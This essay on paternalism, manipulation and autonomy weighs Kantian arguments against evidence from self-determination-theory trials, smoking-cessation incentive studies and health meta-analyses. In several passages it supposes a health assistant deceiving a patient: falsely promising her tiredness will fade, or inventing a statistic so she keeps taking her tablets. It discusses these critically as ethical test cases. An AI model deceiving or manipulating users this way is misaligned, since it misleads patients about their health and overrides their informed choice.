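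Given these results, however, an adviser that only wants agreement now can leave out its reasons or make up plausible ones and expect much the same effect.

### What a Kantian asks of a reason

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant discusses a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. Kant objects that the lender could not possibly agree to being treated this way. The plan works only if the lender doesn't know about it, so he has no chance to accept or refuse it. Yet he may be happy as he hands over the money, and nobody has pressured him.

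Many of Kant's followers infer that we should influence other adults by giving them reasons they can assess for themselves. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, holds that giving people reasons on moral matters is an essential way of recognising their rational agency. Michael Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2017), similarly argues that paternalism is wrong because paternalists substitute their own judgment for the other person's, either about what to pursue or about how to pursue it. He divides rational agency into powers of recognition, discrimination and satisfaction, which are roughly the abilities to see what is worth pursuing, to choose among such things, and to find the means. This division lets him treat some paternalistic acts as worse than others.

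On this view, a reason can work and still be the wrong sort to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several theories of what makes giving a reason manipulative. Claudia Mills says that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good" while knowing that they are bad. Other philosophers think it depends on whether the reasons are actually bad, whatever the speaker believes. Keith Dowding, who writes about democratic debate, would rule out any appeal to reasons the speaker does not accept.

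Dowding's condition would exclude too much in a clinic. Suppose a non-religious doctor tells a patient who fasts during Ramadan that she can take a certain tablet after sunset. The fast is a reason for the patient but not for the doctor, who doesn't pretend otherwise. Feigning a shared faith to win her trust would be objectionable.

True statements can also mislead. The encyclopedia cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Some people defend the surgeon who picks the more persuasive figure on the grounds that he has to describe the risk somehow. The encyclopedia responds with the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people and takes advantage of this to bump a job rival out through the closing doors. The surgeon can give both figures, and an assistant can mention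 the alternative drug before it talks about strokes.

Psychologists and Kantians agree about the more obvious kinds of manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, so the patient gives in for the sake of the relationship. A self-determination theorist would call this controlling, and the patient could report it on a questionnaire. But several philosophers define manipulation as influence the person is unaware of, and a patient can't report what she hasn't noticed. She might have very high scores for choice and understanding, just as people can feel in control when they have no real options.

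### Is it about autonomy at all?

Philosophers disagree about whether deception is wrong because it violates autonomy. If it is, the psychologists may have failed to measure all of autonomy. In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler attribute a view of this kind about deception to the Kantians Barbara Herman, Christine Korsgaard, Thomas Hill and Onora O'Neill. Sarah Buss rejected it in *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005). By Martin and Strudler's account, she denies that the apparent clash between deception and autonomy is the key to why deception is sometimes wrong, and thinks it is a metaphysical mistake to claim that the two essentially clash.

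Her position has some merit. Suppose the assistant falsely tells the woman that her tiredness will probably fade within a month. She compares a month of tiredness with the risk of a stroke and decides to carry on. She has reasoned well and acted on her own values, although one of her premises is false. Everyone reasons from some false premises, and we don't usually say that a person who misreads a train timetable has lost her autonomy.

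Martin and Strudler disagree with Buss and think that autonomy helps explain the wrong. They can point out that whoever designed the assistant to reassure patients in this way chose the woman's premise to get a particular decision out of her, and that no one did this when the premise came from the timetable. This is a real difference in how one party treats another, but it need not affect how the woman reasons or how she feels about her decision.

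This disagreement matters for the sameness premise, that autonomy support and respect protect the same thing. If Buss is right, deceiving someone is wrong for some reason other than damage to her autonomy. If her critics are right, deception does violate autonomy, even though the victim can still fully endorse what she is doing. Neither view supports the idea that respect protects only felt autonomy.

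### When good reasons are unwelcome

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that it can be paternalistic even to offer someone true and relevant reasons and leave the decision to her. He has in mind cases in which the speaker offers reasons because he distrusts the other person's ability to decide, conveys this distrust by offering them, and intrudes on a matter that is hers. The woman's husband might give her the figures on strokes at breakfast because he doubts that she has thought about them. Even if every figure is correct, she learns that he thinks she can't be left to work it out, and she loses the chance to try on her own first.

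Frank advice doesn't count as paternalism on the definition used so far. Tsai's argument is a reason to widen that definition slightly, since the husband is managing how his wife makes the choice. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is *epistemically* paternalistic, meaning that it interferes in someone's inquiry for the good of that inquiry. The label only partly fits the husband, because he interferes with how she makes up her mind for the sake of her health.

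*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, accepts that rational persuasion can be disrespectful. Tsai thinks this is because it undermines the value of the person's life, while the reply argues that it is because it goes against her will. Suppose the husband trusts her judgment completely. She has asked him to drop the subject, but he brings it up again because he has read something interesting. Tsai's conditions don't apply, since he doesn't distrust her, but she still has a complaint. The reply explains that complaint better, and it also explains why the same figures are harmless if she has asked for them.

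A self-determination theorist would also expect the breakfast lecture to go badly, because the husband implies that his wife is incompetent and hasn't asked what she thinks. But this objection depends on how she takes the lecture. If she is used to him and barely notices, her motivation may not suffer, whereas on Tsai's view he has still intruded.

An adviser can't always wait to be asked. If the woman says she doesn't want to discuss her tablets and is going to stop them all tonight, the assistant should still tell her once that stopping suddenly may be dangerous. Mill would allow this, since he thought an official should warn the man at the bridge. If she had agreed to hear the warning, there would be nothing disrespectful about it. Without her agreement, the danger outweighs her wish not to hear about the matter, but the wish still counts, so the assistant should keep the warning short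 and not use it to restart the argument.

### Reasons that satisfy both

A psychologist who wants people to internalise good reasons and a Kantian who wants advisers to respect them could both accept a reason given under these conditions:

1. It is true, as far as the adviser can tell after reasonable care, and it really counts in favour of the choice.
2. The adviser is open about why it recommends that choice, and does not hide facts that the person would expect to hear.
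3. The reason connects with something she cares about, and the adviser has listened for long enough to know what that is.
4. She can reject it without any penalty, and if she has a good objection the adviser will change its advice.
5. She has asked for advice or is willing to hear it, or the danger is serious enough to justify telling her once.

An assistant can meet all of these in a few sentences. It might ask the woman what the tiredness stops her from doing, learn that she has given up her evening choir, and tell her that a different drug may control her blood pressure without making her so tired. If she replies that she has already tried two others, it should not recommend a third as though she had said nothing.

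The evidence supports some of these conditions better than others. The dull-task experiment supports acknowledging what people feel and avoiding pressure, and the research on rationales supports finding out what matters to them, but none of this evidence shows that honesty is necessary. A Kantian would not object to a doctor who states the true risk in a flat voice and lets the patient decide, even if the patient forgets the risk by the time she gets home. The psychologist would say that this doctor has done only part of his job.

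Someone who cares only about welfare has reasons to tell the truth. If the assistant promises that the tiredness will fade and it doesn't, the woman will probably stop the tablets anyway and trust the assistant less. But some false reasons are much safer, because she would be unlikely to find out that they were false. The assistant could invent a figure and tell her that nine out of ten women who thought about stopping were later glad they carried on. She might feel that it had understood her and left the choice to her, and she might take the tablets willingly for years.

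## Counselling and payment as ways to help smokers quit

Trials with smokers last for months or years, whereas the students in the dull-task experiment had only a few minutes to carry on or stop. A chemical test can also show whether someone who claims to have quit really has. Researchers have used such trials to study counselling that supports the smoker's autonomy. They have also used them to study payment for quitting, which self-determination theorists consider controlling because the money is conditional.

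### The Smokers' Health Study

Geoffrey Williams, a doctor at the University of Rochester who has long worked with Deci and Ryan, led the main test of the counselling. His team recruited 1,006 adults around Rochester, New York, through newspaper advertisements and signs in doctors' offices. Participants had to smoke at least five cigarettes a day but did not have to want to quit, and slightly more than half did not want to. The trial is useful for the argument about paternalism because many others enrol only smokers who have already decided to stop.

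In *Cost-Effectiveness of Intensive Tobacco Dependence Intervention* (Pesis-Katz et al., 2011), the comparison group got two pamphlets, their cholesterol results, a list of local services and encouragement to see a doctor. The counselled group got all of this and an invitation to four meetings over six months, the first lasting 50 minutes and the others 20. The counsellor asked how the smoker saw their smoking, told them their risk of heart disease over the next ten years and how far quitting would lower it, and asked how they felt about that. They also discussed what the smoker wanted from life and whether smoking helped or got in the way. The counsellor asked whether the smoker wanted to stop only after these discussions. Smokers who said yes got practical help and could have medication. The others were free to go on smoking, though the counsellor asked them to come back in two months to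 talk again.

The counsellors favoured quitting. In *Self-Determination Theory: Its Application to Health Behavior*, Patrick and Williams (2012) think a clinician should listen to the patient, explicitly recommend quitting, and then say that the decision is the patient's. They add that a heart attack patient would feel abandoned by a doctor who refused to recommend a treatment.

Pesis-Katz and colleagues analysed the 737 participants who had health insurance. After six months, 15.6% of the counselled group and 4.7% of the comparison group reported using no tobacco in the past week. Chemical tests confirmed this for 12.7% and 3.3%. The researchers had lost touch with about a third of each group and counted those people as smokers. Among participants who initially said they did not want to quit within a month, the reported rates were 13.8% and 4.6%. Counselling roughly tripled the reported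 rate even in this group, although most counselled participants kept smoking.

The later follow-ups used stricter measures. *A self-determination multiple risk intervention trial to improve smokers' health* (Williams, McGregor and colleagues, 2006) reports that 6.2% of the counselled group had gone twelve months without tobacco at the 18-month check, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. *The Importance of Supporting Autonomy and Perceived Competence* (Williams, Niemiec and colleagues, 2009) found that the counselled smokers were still more likely to be abstinent two years after the counselling ended. Self-determination theorists would expect the effect to outlast the treatment if people had made the reasons for quitting their own.

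The researchers tested that explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate change. At the start and again at six months, participants reported their motives for quitting and their perceived competence, meaning their confidence that they could quit. Counselling increased both. People whose scores rose more were more likely to be abstinent later, and once the researchers accounted for these increases, counselling explained less of the difference between the groups. Patrick and Williams add that autonomous motivation worked partly through medication, since smokers who wanted to quit for their own reasons were more likely to use it. The same pattern held in the comparison group, though the changes were smaller.

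In *Testing a self-determination theory intervention for motivating tobacco cessation*, Williams, McGregor and colleagues (2006) conclude that autonomy support plays a causal role in helping smokers quit. Random assignment shows that the treatment as a whole caused more people to quit, but participants' motives weren't randomly assigned. By six months some participants had already stopped smoking, and someone who has gone eight weeks without a cigarette has good reason to feel confident and to say that quitting matters to her. Quitting could therefore have raised participants' scores for motivation and confidence, even if motivation and confidence also helped them quit.

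### More support or more treatment

The counselled group also got more time with a counsellor and used more medication. Smokers who attended all four meetings had 110 minutes of counselling, while the comparison group received pamphlets. About 20% of the insured smokers in the counselled group used nicotine patches, compared with 9% in the comparison group, and 16% used bupropion, a drug that reduces craving, compared with 9%. Autonomy support may explain some of the difference in medication use, because people who have decided to quit will look for help. But the counselled smokers could also get a prescription through the study, while the others had to arrange one themselves.

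A later trial by the same team suggests that the amount of treatment matters a good deal. *Outcomes of the Smoker's Health Project* (Williams, Niemiec and colleagues, 2016) compared treatments based on self-determination theory. One offered six contacts over six months and another eight over twelve months. Among people who completed their treatment, 15.7% of the twelve-month group achieved twelve months of abstinence, compared with 3.8% of the six-month group, and 77.7% used medication, compared with 43.0%. Both treatments had the same philosophy, so it can't explain the difference. However, people who complete a year of treatment may be more determined to quit than those who complete six months.

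The same difficulty affects a trial in Hong Kong emergency departments. Li, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of a Brief Self-determination Theory–Based Smoking Cessation Intervention for Smokers*, randomly assigned 1,571 smokers to brief counselling or a leaflet. Tests confirmed that 6.7% of the counselled smokers and 2.8% of those given a leaflet had quit at six months. This is encouraging for busy hospitals, but smokers might also have done better than the leaflet group if a nurse had briefly told them to quit.

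To isolate the effect of support, researchers have to keep the treatment the same and vary only how it is delivered. Williams and Deci did this in an earlier trial with 27 doctors and more than 300 of their patients, described in *Activating patients for smoking cessation through physician autonomy support* (2001). Each doctor used a supportive style with some patients, asking for their views and giving reasons, and a controlling style with others, dominating the conversation and telling them what to do. The order was random, and the doctors followed the same official guidelines in both styles. Independent raters listened to tapes of the consultations, and the researchers followed the patients for 30 months.

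*Facilitating autonomous motivation for smoking cessation* (Williams, Gagné and colleagues, 2002) reports that the doctor's style had no direct effect on quit rates but was indirectly connected to them. Patients took a more active part in supportive consultations, and those who took a more active part were more likely to quit.

An indirect connection like this may make very little practical difference. If, to use invented numbers, a supportive style raised the share of active patients from 40% to 50%, and 12% of active patients quit compared with 8% of the rest, the overall quit rate would rise from 9.6% to 10%. No trial of this size could detect that difference. Some of the active patients were probably also readier to quit before the visit, and if so, even this small gain overstates the effect of the doctor's manner.

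The trial compares support with pressure much more directly than the Smokers' Health Study does, and its result provides little evidence for the welfare premise. But it doesn't show that controlling doctors are just as good as supportive ones. It involved one short conversation, and a few bossy sentences may have little effect on someone who has known her doctor for years.

### Payment for quitting

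Patrick and Williams give the example of a man who stops smoking because his employer offered him $800, and place his motive at the controlled end of the range. Real employers have since made the same offer.

Kevin Volpp and colleagues (2009), in *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation*, enrolled 878 employees of a large American company. Everyone received information about local stop-smoking programmes. Half could also earn $100 for completing a programme, $250 for quitting within six months, and $400 for staying off cigarettes for another six months. At the check for the last payment, 14.7% of the paid group and 5.0% of the others were abstinent. Six months later, with no further payments on offer, the figures were 9.4% and 3.6%.

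Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, offered up to $800 to employees of a pharmacy chain and their friends and relatives. Some could earn the money just by quitting. Others had to deposit $150 of their own, which they would lose if they smoked, for the chance to get it back with $650 more. After six months, 15.7% of people offered simple rewards had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 10.2% of those offered the deposit schemes and 6.0% of those who received only the usual help. Nine out of ten accepted the simple reward, but only about one in seven agreed to make a deposit. Among people willing to make one, deposits seemed to work better than simple rewards.

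| Trial | Treated group | Comparison group | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers' Health Study, insured smokers | 15.6% | 4.7% | No tobacco in the past week, at 6 months |
| Smokers' Health Study, all smokers | 6.2% | 2.4% | Twelve months without tobacco, at 18 months |
| Volpp and colleagues, last payment | 14.7% | 5.0% | Confirmed abstinence, at 9 or 12 months |
| Volpp and colleagues, after payment | 9.4% | 3.6% | Confirmed abstinence, at 15 or 18 months |
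| Halpern and colleagues, simple rewards | 15.7% | 6.0% | Continuous abstinence, at 6 months |

The trials enrolled different people and measured different things, so the table can't show whether counselling or payment works better. Both can clearly help some people quit who otherwise would have kept smoking.

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has pooled the results of trials that paid smokers to quit. In the 2025 edition of its review, *Incentives for smoking cessation*, Caitlin Notley and colleagues estimate that about 10 in 100 people offered incentives have quit after six months or more, compared with 7 in 100 of those not offered them. Some trials were still paying people at the final check, which could have made the effect look more lasting than it is. When the reviewers left such trials out in the 2019 edition, incentives still raised the quit rate by 40%, compared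 with 49% across all the trials.

### Does payment spoil the motive?

Self-determination theory began partly with the discovery that rewards can reduce motivation. In an experiment Deci published in 1971, students worked on a wooden puzzle that most people enjoy. He paid some of them for each solution in one session and then stopped. During breaks, when they could do as they liked, the formerly paid students spent less time on the puzzle than they had before he paid them. Students he never paid showed no such decline.

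Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments of this sort in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. Tangible rewards that people expected, and had to earn by doing the task or doing it well, reduced the time they later chose to spend on it. Unexpected rewards did not have this effect, and praise tended to increase interest. The explanation is that a person who is paid for something she enjoys begins to see the money as her reason for doing it, so she has less reason to continue when the money stops.

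This is known as the undermining effect, and it can occur only when people already enjoy the activity. Ryan and colleagues note that this part of the theory concerned only intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is enjoyable. Deci, Koestner and Ryan did not find the effect with dull tasks. Hardly anybody enjoys giving up nicotine, so the puzzle experiments are not evidence that payment will make smokers less likely to quit.

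According to the theory, a smoker who quits for money may still never find a reason of her own, in which case the effect should disappear when the payments end. Volpp's results give this limited support. Six months after the last payment, the abstinence rate had fallen to 64% of its earlier level in the paid group and 72% in the unpaid group, so quitting seems to have been slightly less durable with payment. But the paid group's abstinence rate was still much higher.

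The faster decline also doesn't show that money damaged anyone's motives. Suppose that the 5 in 100 who would have quit without payment were just as likely to stay abstinent when paid. Then payment added about 10 quitters, of whom about 6 were still abstinent at the end. These extra quitters were presumably less determined, since the others would have quit without payment. Relapses among them would lower the overall share of quitters who stayed abstinent, even if payment didn't weaken anyone's own reasons for quitting.

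Paying smokers to quit may have an effect that lasts after the payments stop, because quitting gets easier. Withdrawal is worst in the first weeks, and someone who gets through them for $250 may find that she can climb the stairs more comfortably and no longer thinks about cigarettes at breakfast. By the time the money stops, she may have other reasons not to smoke. But if someone paid the woman with the blood-pressure tablets $2 a day to take them, she would be as tired after a year as at the start, and she still would not be able to feel her risk of a stroke going down. Evidence that temporary payment helps smokers is therefore poor evidence that it would help her.

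What a scheme pays for also matters. Susan Curry and colleagues (1991) sent self-help materials to about 1,200 smokers and gave some of them rewards for using the materials, others personal feedback, and others both. The rewards got more people to use the materials but did not help them quit. Self-determination theorists could take this as evidence that money produces compliance without commitment. An economist might reply that the study rewarded people for using the materials, not for quitting, and that use did increase.

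### Payment for drug-free tests

Contingency management applies the same idea to drug treatment. A patient gives urine samples several times a week and earns something for each one that is free of the drug. In the version that Stephen Higgins and colleagues developed for cocaine, the first clean sample was worth a voucher for $2.50, and each further one in a row was worth $1.25 more than the last, so the nth paid

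$2.50 + $1.25 × (n − 1)

Patients also earned a $10 bonus for every three clean samples in a row. A positive or missed test returned the payment to $2.50. A patient with twelve consecutive clean samples would therefore earn $17.50 for the next one if she abstained, but would drop back to $2.50 if she used cocaine. The longer her run of clean samples, the more money she would lose by lapsing, which matters because success might tempt her to think that a single lapse would do little harm.

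Payment works well while it lasts. In a trial by Higgins and colleagues (1994), 75% of patients who could earn vouchers completed 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% of those who got only the same counselling. The evidence is weaker after the payments stop. Ginley and colleagues (2021) pooled 23 trials of contingency management and found that the odds of a drug-free test were still about 22% higher roughly half a year later. Benishek and colleagues (2014), who looked only at schemes offering chances to win prizes, found that the advantage had disappeared by six months.

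In their review of self-determination theory in adult treatment for substance use, Herchenroeder, Kracke-Bock and colleagues (2024) mention greater persistence among the benefits that researchers associate with supportive settings. The fading effect that Benishek and colleagues found is roughly what the theory would predict for a controlling setting. But neither group found that paid patients ended up worse off than unpaid ones, and a few months without cocaine may be worth having even if the patient later relapses.

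### Can payment support autonomy?

Self-determination theorists can reply that a reward can work as pressure or as information that a person is doing well, depending on how it is offered. Ryan, Valerie Mims and Koestner (1983) gave students rewards for their performance and found that these damaged their interest less when the experimenter's words were informative rather than controlling. A clinic could let patients decide whether to join and what to work towards, explain why it offers vouchers, and respond to a positive test without scolding. Patrick and Williams also point out that people often have several kinds of motive at once, so someone could quit partly for $800 and partly because she wants to see her grandchildren grow up.

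People interviewed for *Understanding perspectives on smoking cessation based on Self-Determination Theory* thought that outside pressure was not enough for lasting change, but accepted that the financial benefits of quitting could help.

Self-determination theorists risk calling a payment supportive whenever it succeeds and controlling whenever it fails. They could avoid this by defining a supportive offer in advance and then running a trial with four groups, with or without payment and with either a supportive or a controlling counsellor. If payment led to more lasting abstinence with a supportive counsellor than with a controlling one, there would be some independent evidence for this distinction. Most payment trials record whether people quit but collect little information about how the offer felt to them.

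### Is it disrespectful to pay someone?

A Kantian has less reason to worry about payment than a self-determination theorist does. Unlike the false promise in Kant's example, a payment scheme works only if the smoker knows about it. She can read the terms, decide that her cigarettes are worth more than $800, and keep smoking. If she accepts, she has consented, so the scheme is not paternalistic on the definition used so far. An employer that only wants to reduce its insurance costs would not be acting paternalistically in any case, since it isn't trying to help her.

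A smoker who is offered money to quit still weighs the offer herself, and money is a real consideration for most people. People also take money for early shifts and unpleasant jobs, and no one thinks their employers have insulted their ability to reason. The objection that payment bypasses the smoker's judgment about her health and buys her decision would be fair if the payer hid relevant facts or used the money to avoid answering her questions.

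The objection is stronger when refusing would leave the smoker badly off. Patrick and Williams compare the man offered $800 with another who stops smoking because his surgeon refuses to perform a bypass operation until he does. They classify both motives as external, but a Kantian would want to separate them. The first man loses nothing he already had if he says no, while the second may lose an operation he needs. The surgeon might still have a good medical reason, such as a much higher risk of complications, but then he is explaining when surgery is safe and not simply using the operation to change the man's habits.

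Employers can present a penalty as a reward. A company could raise every smoker's insurance premium by $800 a year and call the discount for non-smokers a reward. Smokers would gain as much money by quitting as in Halpern's trial, but those who wanted to be left alone would now have to pay the higher premium. Courts that order people into drug treatment go further, because they can impose criminal penalties on those who refuse.

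### What this means for the welfare premise

The welfare premise holds only if autonomy support always does better than controlling guidance. In the Smokers' Health Study, supportive counselling did better than pamphlets, but pamphlets are not controlling guidance. When doctors varied only their style, researchers did not detect a direct effect on quitting. Conditional payment, which self-determination theory counts as controlling, did better than information alone.

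Payment can also improve on counselling. In *Financial incentives for smoking cessation in pregnancy* (2015), David Tappin and colleagues offered about 600 pregnant smokers in Glasgow the usual specialist help with quitting, and offered half of them up to £400 in shopping vouchers as well. Late in pregnancy, 22.5% of the women offered vouchers had stopped smoking, compared with 8.6% of the others. Part of the aim was to protect the babies, not only to benefit the women. Still, the result is evidence against the view that guidance without conditional rewards is always best for people.

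A defender of the premise could answer that abstinence is only part of welfare. Pesis-Katz and colleagues argue that a treatment that got people to quit but undermined their autonomy would be unsuitable for medical practice, because supporting autonomy is as important an outcome as improving wellbeing. Many doctors would agree, but this is an ethical judgment that quit rates can't support. It also implies that a treatment could achieve one outcome without the other, in which case someone who cared only about health would have to choose differently.

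An employer who wanted its staff to live longer would have good reason to offer smokers both supportive counselling and money for quitting, and to let them refuse either. There is little reason to object to this scheme on grounds of respect. The same scheme can therefore be justified by both welfare and respect, but self-determination theory does not explain why, since it classes the payments as controlling.

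## Pooled trials in health care and how strong they are

Besides the smoking trials, researchers have tested autonomy support with people who want to exercise more, eat better or manage a chronic illness, and several research teams have pooled the results. At the end of treatment, the pooled effects are sizeable for how patients feel about their care, smaller for their motives and mood, and close to zero for their physical health.

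### Surveys of patients who feel supported

*Self-Determination Theory Applied to Health Contexts* (Ng, Ntoumanis and colleagues, 2012) combined 184 data sets from health care and health promotion. Patients who saw their practitioners as supportive tended to report more autonomy, competence and relatedness, and patients who reported more of these tended to be healthier. The Association for Psychological Science titled its press release *Supporting Patient Autonomy Is Critical to Improving Health*, which goes further than these data support. Most of the data sets did not come from experiments, as several of the same researchers acknowledge in a later review, *A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain* (Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues, 2020).

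Ng and colleagues also fitted a model to the pooled correlations, and the later review gives its main results. Patients who rated their practitioners one standard deviation more supportive scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on felt autonomy, 0.33 higher on competence and 0.47 higher on relatedness. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) Competence had a coefficient of 0.39 for psychological health and 0.20 for physical health, while the coefficients for autonomous motivation were only 0.06 and 0.11.

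Multiplying the coefficients along a route gives the difference in health that the model predicts from a difference in support. Through competence, one standard deviation more support predicts psychological health about 0.13 standard deviations better (0.33 × 0.39). The route through felt autonomy has an extra step, because felt autonomy predicts autonomous motivation, which in turn predicts health. The predicted difference along that route is about 0.003 standard deviations (0.41 × 0.13 × 0.06).

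The comparison is a little unfair to autonomy. Patients who like their doctor probably give high scores for all three needs, and this overlap can make estimates of each need's separate effect unreliable. Still, it is awkward for the convergence argument that competence matters most, because a nurse can increase competence without supporting autonomy. Even a bossy nurse can make the woman with the tablets feel more competent by teaching her to measure her blood pressure at home.

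Surveys like these also tend to exaggerate the links between feelings. The same patient usually rates her doctor, her motives and her mood, and a cheerful person may give high marks to all of them. If general cheerfulness accounted for 30% of the variation in scores on each of two questionnaires, the scores would correlate at 0.30 even if doctors had no effect on anyone's mood. Ryan and colleagues, who reviewed 60 meta-analyses of self-determination theory, accept that shared methods and overlapping content can affect the size of a correlation.

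Health may also affect support. A doctor can be relaxed and generous with a patient whose blood pressure is under control, and may nag one whose pressure keeps rising. If so, healthy patients will report more support even if it did nothing to make them healthy. Ng and colleagues did find that some links were stronger in the experimental studies, including the link between felt autonomy and physical activity, so weak designs don't explain all the links. But a correlation between two questionnaires is still only a correlation, even if the people who filled them in were taking part in an experiment. To test whether support improves health, we have to compare the groups that the experimenters treated differently.

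### How large is an effect of 0.3?

Gillison, Rouse and colleagues (2019) pooled results from 74 intervention studies in *A meta-analysis of techniques to promote motivation for health behaviour change*. According to Ntoumanis and colleagues' summary, the interventions raised patients' ratings of autonomy support by 0.84 standard deviations, their felt autonomy by 0.81, competence by 0.63, autonomous motivation by 0.41 and relatedness by 0.28.

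The first figure is mainly a check that the treatment happened. If a clinic trains its counsellors to offer choices, patients should notice those choices. The effect on motives is about half as large. Gillison and colleagues did not calculate effects on behaviour or health, and they included some studies that aimed to improve athletes' performance.

Standardised differences are hard to picture, but researchers can convert them into a comparison between two people. Suppose that scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average treated person scores 0.3 higher than the average untreated one. Pick one person at random from each group and subtract the untreated person's score from the treated person's. Over many such pairs, the difference averages 0.3, and its standard deviation is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The treated person is ahead whenever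 the difference is above zero, and zero lies 0.3/1.41, or 0.21, standard deviations below the average difference. A normal distribution has about 58% of its area above that point. In general, the chance that the treated person is ahead is

Φ(d / √2)

where d is the standardised difference and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value.

A treated person does better than an untreated one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. The gain is modest, but it may be well worth having if a doctor only has to ask a few more questions.

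The 58% doesn't measure the share of patients who benefit. An average gain of 0.3 standard deviations could mean that everyone gains 0.3, or that 80% of patients gain 0.5 while the other 20% lose 0.5. The pooled figure is the same in both cases, so it doesn't rule out the kind of exceptions that cause trouble for Mill's rule.

### Effects on behaviour and health

Ntoumanis and colleagues pooled 73 studies with 30,088 participants, 58 of which assigned people or groups to treatment at random. Each study had to measure at least one of the theory's concepts and at least one aspect of health or health behaviour. The last column of the table converts their averages using the formula above.

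| Outcome | Studies | Standardised difference (95% interval) | Chance that a treated person does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health behaviour, end of treatment | 49 | 0.45 (0.33 to 0.57) | 62% |
| Health behaviour, last follow-up | 28 | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.38) | 58% |
| Physical health, end of treatment | 16 | 0.04 (−0.15 to 0.23) | 51% |
| Physical health, last follow-up | 14 | 0.28 (0.03 to 0.53) | 58% |
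| Psychological health, end of treatment | 22 | 0.29 (0.14 to 0.45) | 58% |
| Psychological health, last follow-up | 10 | 0.14 (−0.09 to 0.36) | 54% |

The effect on behaviour is the most secure of these. It is smaller at follow-up, but this may not be because it fades, since fewer studies followed people up and those studies may have differed from the others in other ways. The last follow-up came anywhere from one week to 30 months after treatment, so the average is a poor guide to how long the effect lasts.

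The results for physical health are not a firm basis for health advice, because their significance depends on whether a single study is included. In their abstract, Ntoumanis and colleagues report small positive changes in physical health at the end of treatment. But the average of all 16 studies is almost zero, and it becomes significant only when the researchers remove one outlying study, which raises it to 0.13. At follow-up, the average of all 14 studies is 0.28, which is significant, but it is no longer significant after they remove one study.

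Ntoumanis and colleagues call the effects modest and heterogeneous, meaning that the studies disagreed by more than chance would explain. For health behaviour, they estimate that chance does not explain about 86% of the variation between results. A rough calculation from that figure and the 95% interval suggests that the true effect varies across studies with a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the true effects follow a normal distribution around 0.45, roughly one treatment in eight does nothing for behaviour or makes it worse. Some of this variation must come from differences in how researchers measured behaviour and how carefully they worked. But the welfare premise is that autonomy support is better *wherever* the choice arises, and an average of 0.45 with this much variation shows at most that it is often better.

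The theory predicts that the treatments change behaviour by changing motives, and behaviour did improve more in studies where support and autonomous motivation rose more. Autonomous motivation rose by 0.30 standard deviations overall, while controlled motivation hardly changed. So the treatments seem to have given people reasons of their own without removing the guilt or outside pressure they already felt. *Does Increasing Autonomous Motivation or Perceived Competence Lead to Health Behavior Change* (2021), another meta-analysis, concludes that autonomous motivation and perceived competence are both valid targets for treatment, but that researchers need to find more effective ways to change them.

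The link between motives and behaviour is still a correlation across studies, because nobody assigned some studies to produce a large change in motivation. A team with skilled counsellors might improve both motivation and exercise, even if it was their practical advice that increased exercise.

### What the treatments contained

In their review, Ntoumanis and colleagues looked for 17 supportive techniques. Six supported autonomy, such as offering choices, acknowledging feelings and avoiding controlling language. Seven supported competence, such as setting suitable challenges, solving problems and making a plan, and four supported relatedness, such as showing warmth. On average, the treated groups received 7.4 more of these techniques than the comparison groups. The researchers also looked for 43 general techniques for changing behaviour, because a treatment could work through one of those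 instead.

A successful trial of a bundled treatment like this shows that the bundle works, but not that its support for autonomy caused the benefit. Someone who wants to walk more may need a plan for rainy days more than a reminder that the choice is hers, and a controlling coach could give her the same plan and tell her to follow it.

Ntoumanis and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of each supportive technique by comparing studies that used it with studies that did not. Studies that offered choices did not have significantly larger effects on felt autonomy or autonomous motivation. The total number of techniques made no significant difference either. Identifying barriers to change was associated with larger gains in autonomous motivation, and so was expressing confidence that the person could succeed, once the researchers had removed outliers. Both techniques support competence. Giving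 a meaningful rationale was associated with larger gains in felt autonomy, again only after the researchers had removed outliers, which fits the dull-task experiment.

These comparisons are weak evidence for or against any single technique. The researchers made more than 300 of them, and at the usual 5% threshold about 15 would look significant by chance. Most also relied on fewer than 25 studies, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Gillison and colleagues, who made similar comparisons, could not identify which techniques mattered and suggested that a combination may be necessary. That may be right, but the results would look the same if some techniques did nothing and researchers had not yet identified them.

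### What the treatments were compared with

The comparison groups are a greater problem for the argument about paternalism. Ntoumanis and colleagues compared the group in each study that received the most support with the group that received the least. The group with the least support might have been pressured, but it might also have been given a leaflet, a place on a waiting list or an ordinary appointment. The Smokers' Health Study, which used pamphlets for comparison, has the same problem. Such trials can show that supportive counselling is better than what people usually get, which a health service needs to know when deciding whether to pay for it, but they can't show that it is better than firm orders or a cash reward from an equally attentive counsellor.

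Ordinary care may already be fairly supportive. A diabetes nurse who has never heard of self-determination theory may listen to patients, explain things and let them choose. A trial against ordinary care would then compare more support with slightly less, so a small effect would not count strongly against the theory. Using a waiting list as the comparison can make the effect look larger than it is, because people who know that help is coming may put off trying to change.

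Only 26% of the studies kept participants from knowing which treatment they were getting, and only 11% kept this from the people who collected the data. Researchers can hardly hide the treatment from someone who has had six conversations with a counsellor. But if she liked her counsellor, she may report a little more exercise than she did, or feel that she ought to sound motivated. Blood tests and movement sensors reduce this problem. Researchers can often measure physical health in these ways, and the pooled effect on physical health at the end of treatment was close to zero.

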